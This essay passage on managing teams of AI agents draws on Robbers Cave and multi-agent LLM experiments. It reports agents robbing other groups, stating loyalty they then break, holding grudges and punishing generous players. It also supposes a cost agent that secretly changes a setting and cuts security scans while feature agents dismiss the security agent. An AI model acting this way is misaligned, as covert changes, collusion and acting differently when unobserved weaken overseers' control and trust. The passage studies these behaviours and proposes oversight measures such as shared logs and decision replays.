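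Agents' statements about their loyalty poorly predict what they will do. In a version with three groups, one group excluded and robbed another for five rounds. GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra agents in the victimized group all said they would stay, but they all gave up three of their ten points to leave when Chen offered them that option.

These results are a reason for the software company to be careful with team names and log contents. If the log shows feature agents approving one another's work and dismissing the security agent, a new feature agent may do the same. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) also found that a meaningless group label influenced a model's answers more than a real difference in architecture or the difference between humans and AI did. That test had only one round and used scripted colleagues, so the effect might fade as agents work together.

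### Common enemies and shared goals

The classic study of how hostile groups come to cooperate took place in 1954 at a summer camp at Robbers Cave, Oklahoma. Muzafer Sherif's *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* describes how researchers formed two groups of boys, aged about 11 and 12, who had not known one another. A tournament in which only one group could win prizes led to insults, fights and raids on cabins. When the researchers then had the groups eat and watch a film together, the boys traded more abuse.

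A series of *superordinate goals*, which both groups badly wanted and neither could reach alone, reduced the hostility. The boys had to deal with a water shortage, pool their resources to get a film, and fix the only vehicle that could fetch food when everyone was hungry. By the end, 23% of the friends chosen by one group belonged to the other, up from almost none during the conflict. In the other group, the figure was 36%. The harshest judgments, such as "all of them are stinkers", fell from 21% to 1.5% of one group's ratings and from 36.5% to 6% of the other's.

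The result depends partly on how the boys met. At a 1953 camp, the boys made friends before the researchers divided them into groups. *Necessarily collectivistic* (Platow and Hunter, 2014) reports that they stayed friendly enough during the competition that the staff faked a raid to make them blame each other. Tyerman and Spencer also found more friendliness than hostility in a later replication. Preventing hostility may therefore be easier than ending it.

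A common enemy can also unite groups. Sherif used one successfully in 1949 but left it out in 1954 because uniting some groups against others leads to bigger conflicts. It also doesn't work reliably among AI agents. When an outside group attacked them, GPT-4o agents favored their own group by 2.4 points more than before, while GPT-5.1 agents favored it by 2.0 points less. Chen found no general effect across models.

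*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi et al., 2025) split 25 agents with human-like personas into two groups in a virtual town. The researchers repeatedly told some agents that the other group threatened their safety and resources, and told others that it threatened their values. Threats to safety and resources increased hostile acts about twice as much as threats to values did. Hostility fell after friendly or neutral contact between the groups.

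Contact was linked to lower hostility among the agents, but it made things worse among the boys at Robbers Cave. These results may not conflict, because Abdurahman and colleagues counted only contact that was not hostile, whereas the boys' shared meals often turned into fights. The agents' contact also arose on its own, so calmer moments in the town may explain both the contact and the lower hostility.

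The boys found their goals compelling because they were thirsty and hungry. An AI agent has no such needs, and a sentence about "our shared mission" may have little effect. Even in games where agents succeeded or failed as a team, *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation* found that labels naming each agent's model family made cooperation worse. A company can copy the structure of a superordinate goal more easily than the feeling. For example, it could mark neither the security task nor the cost task as complete until every upload is checked and the bill is below $12,000. Neither agent could then finish without the other. This still depends on the agents' drive to complete tasks, which is strong in current agents.

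### Socialization and sanctions

In *socialization*, newcomers learn a group's norms until they follow them without orders. People learn partly because they want to belong. Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1954) report in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* that boys at Robbers Cave who broke their group's norms faced ridicule, the silent treatment, threats and occasionally blows.

An AI agent gets most of its socialization in training, before it joins the company. Wang's audit experiment shows how well this can work. The case file had no instructions for treating an explanation unsupported by documents, so the agents had to apply auditing standards they already knew. In 371 of 432 trials, they reached the estimate that the evidence supported. They also behaved alike where professional rules were explicit, for instance about job offers from clients, and differed where the rules left room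 for judgment. A company that relies on norms learned in training should therefore test its agents on cases that the written rules don't settle.

Groups of people also enforce norms by punishing those who break them. Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with a public goods game in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Seven agents played 15 rounds and could choose between a group that allowed fines and rewards and one that didn't. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pool. The pool grew by 60%, and the group's members shared it equally. If all seven were in one group, an agent got back only 0.23 of each token it contributed, so, fines and rewards aside, it did best by giving nothing. In the group that allowed fines and rewards, an agent could spend one token to take three from another agent or to give another agent one.

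| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Fines per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama agents cooperated about as much as people but hardly ever fined anyone. The possibility of a fine may explain their cooperation, but a trained habit of cooperating seems at least as likely. The two o-series models, which reason at length before answering, cooperated less, and most o1-mini agents gave little or nothing. All these models are old, so the results don't show that current reasoning models are selfish.

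Sanctions can also punish the wrong agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that small models punished more generous players more. For each extra unit a player contributed, the smallest of three models punished that player by 0.62 more units and the largest by 0.41. The models with the strongest pattern showed it in the first round, so in their case it wasn't revenge for earlier fines. A company that let agents fine one another could discourage the helpful ones.

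*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that because the experimenter supplies the payoffs in games like these, the experiments show that models can sustain norms but not what models treat as important when nobody is scoring them.

### Job rotation

Firms move people between departments so that they understand both and keep friends in each. In 1977, Anders Edström and Jay Galbraith argued that multinational companies transfer managers between countries partly to build such personal ties. Lawrence and Lorsch's best-qualified integrators had also worked in more than one department.

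The company can turn its security agent into a cost agent by changing the instructions, but the agent may bring little experience from the security role. Lattimer and colleagues note that agents often fail to carry lessons from one task to the next, even with a memory system.

The personal ties are also weak. In Chen's experiment, agents that changed groups favored strangers from the new group over strangers from the old one on 14 of 15 OpenAI models. Some models stayed generous to old colleagues who had treated them well, while others switched completely. On 11 models, agents in the new group gave an established member about nine points and a newcomer about one.

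Letting the cost agent read the security agent's records would be simpler than moving it to the security role. The company could also give the cost agent's proposal to a copy of that agent with the security agent's instructions and ask for objections. This is practical because an agent, unlike a person, can easily change roles for five minutes.

### Trust built over repeated dealings

People who expect to meet again have a reason to treat each other well, just as the sellers in the pricing game had a reason to keep their agreement. But this works only if the other side remembers. Suppose two agents each earn 3 per task when they cooperate. An agent that cheats a trusting colleague earns 5, and two agents that distrust each other earn 1 each. Over four tasks, cooperating throughout earns 12, while cheating on the first task earns 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8. If the colleague starts every task with no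 memory of earlier ones, cheating earns 5 each time, or 20. Even with memory, an agent that knew which task was the last could earn 14 by cheating only then, so it helps if agents don't know when the tasks will end.

Agents can behave as if they trusted or resented one another when they have records to consult. One such record is *gossip*, or comments about others' conduct. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies self-interested agents that exchange gossip. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient*, the study shows that gossip can sustain cooperation when each agent reads the others' messages before acting.

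Trust develops better among agents built on some models than on others. In an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, later generations of agents learned from earlier ones. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and declined among GPT-4o agents, while groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents often collapsed. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* reports that even the successes depended on favorable starting conditions.

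Chen also tested how agents recover from betrayal. Two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds while the rest went along. Then one of four things happened: the offenders apologized, the offenders returned the points, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them, or nobody did anything. Fifteen rounds later, GPT-5.6 Terra agents favored their own group by 2.3 points if nobody had done anything, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after repayment and 9.3 after a reprimand. On the stronger models, the victims still gave the offenders almost nothing.

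This suggests that a company should correct an agent in front of its colleagues. If the cost agent secretly changes a setting, a note from the release manager in the shared log may improve cooperation more than an apology in a private message. The company could also clear both agents' memories of the quarrel, which it can't do with people. But if one agent really had been cheating, the other would lose a useful warning.

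### Missing weaknesses and replayed decisions

Some human motives cause problems that managers have to fix. Tired people skip checks, proud people defend bad decisions, and department heads may hire more staff than they need because running a larger department pays better. An AI agent doesn't get tired, although its work can deteriorate as its context fills up. It has no salary to raise, but it may still take resources that make its task easier.

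Of these human motives, wounded pride is the least safe to rule out in AI agents. In Chen's study, agents that had been betrayed reported bad moods and refused to give points to their persecutors long after the mistreatment had stopped. Colleagues would experience this behavior as a grudge, whatever its cause.

A company can also investigate an AI agent's decision in a way it can't with a person's, by returning the agent to the moment before the decision, changing one fact and letting it decide again. Wang took 432 initial estimates and continued each with 15 different messages, for 6,480 replies. Because every message followed the same estimates, the differences between replies came from the messages or from chance. An employee asked the same question 15 times would remember the earlier answers.

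The software company could use replays to find out whether its cost agent cut the scans because it lacked information. Suppose the agent cuts them in 90 of 100 replays with the original log. If the number falls to 20 when the log also describes an attack that scanning stopped, a better log would help. If it falls only to 88, the company should look at the agent's instructions instead.

Replays can test motives in the same way. The company could add a sentence to the replay saying that other agents will consult the record of this decision. If the agent then behaves better, it acts as if it cared about its reputation, but it may also behave worse when it thinks nobody will look. The company would have to repeat the test each time it changes the model and run it on a copy of the system so that the replayed agent can't touch customers' files.
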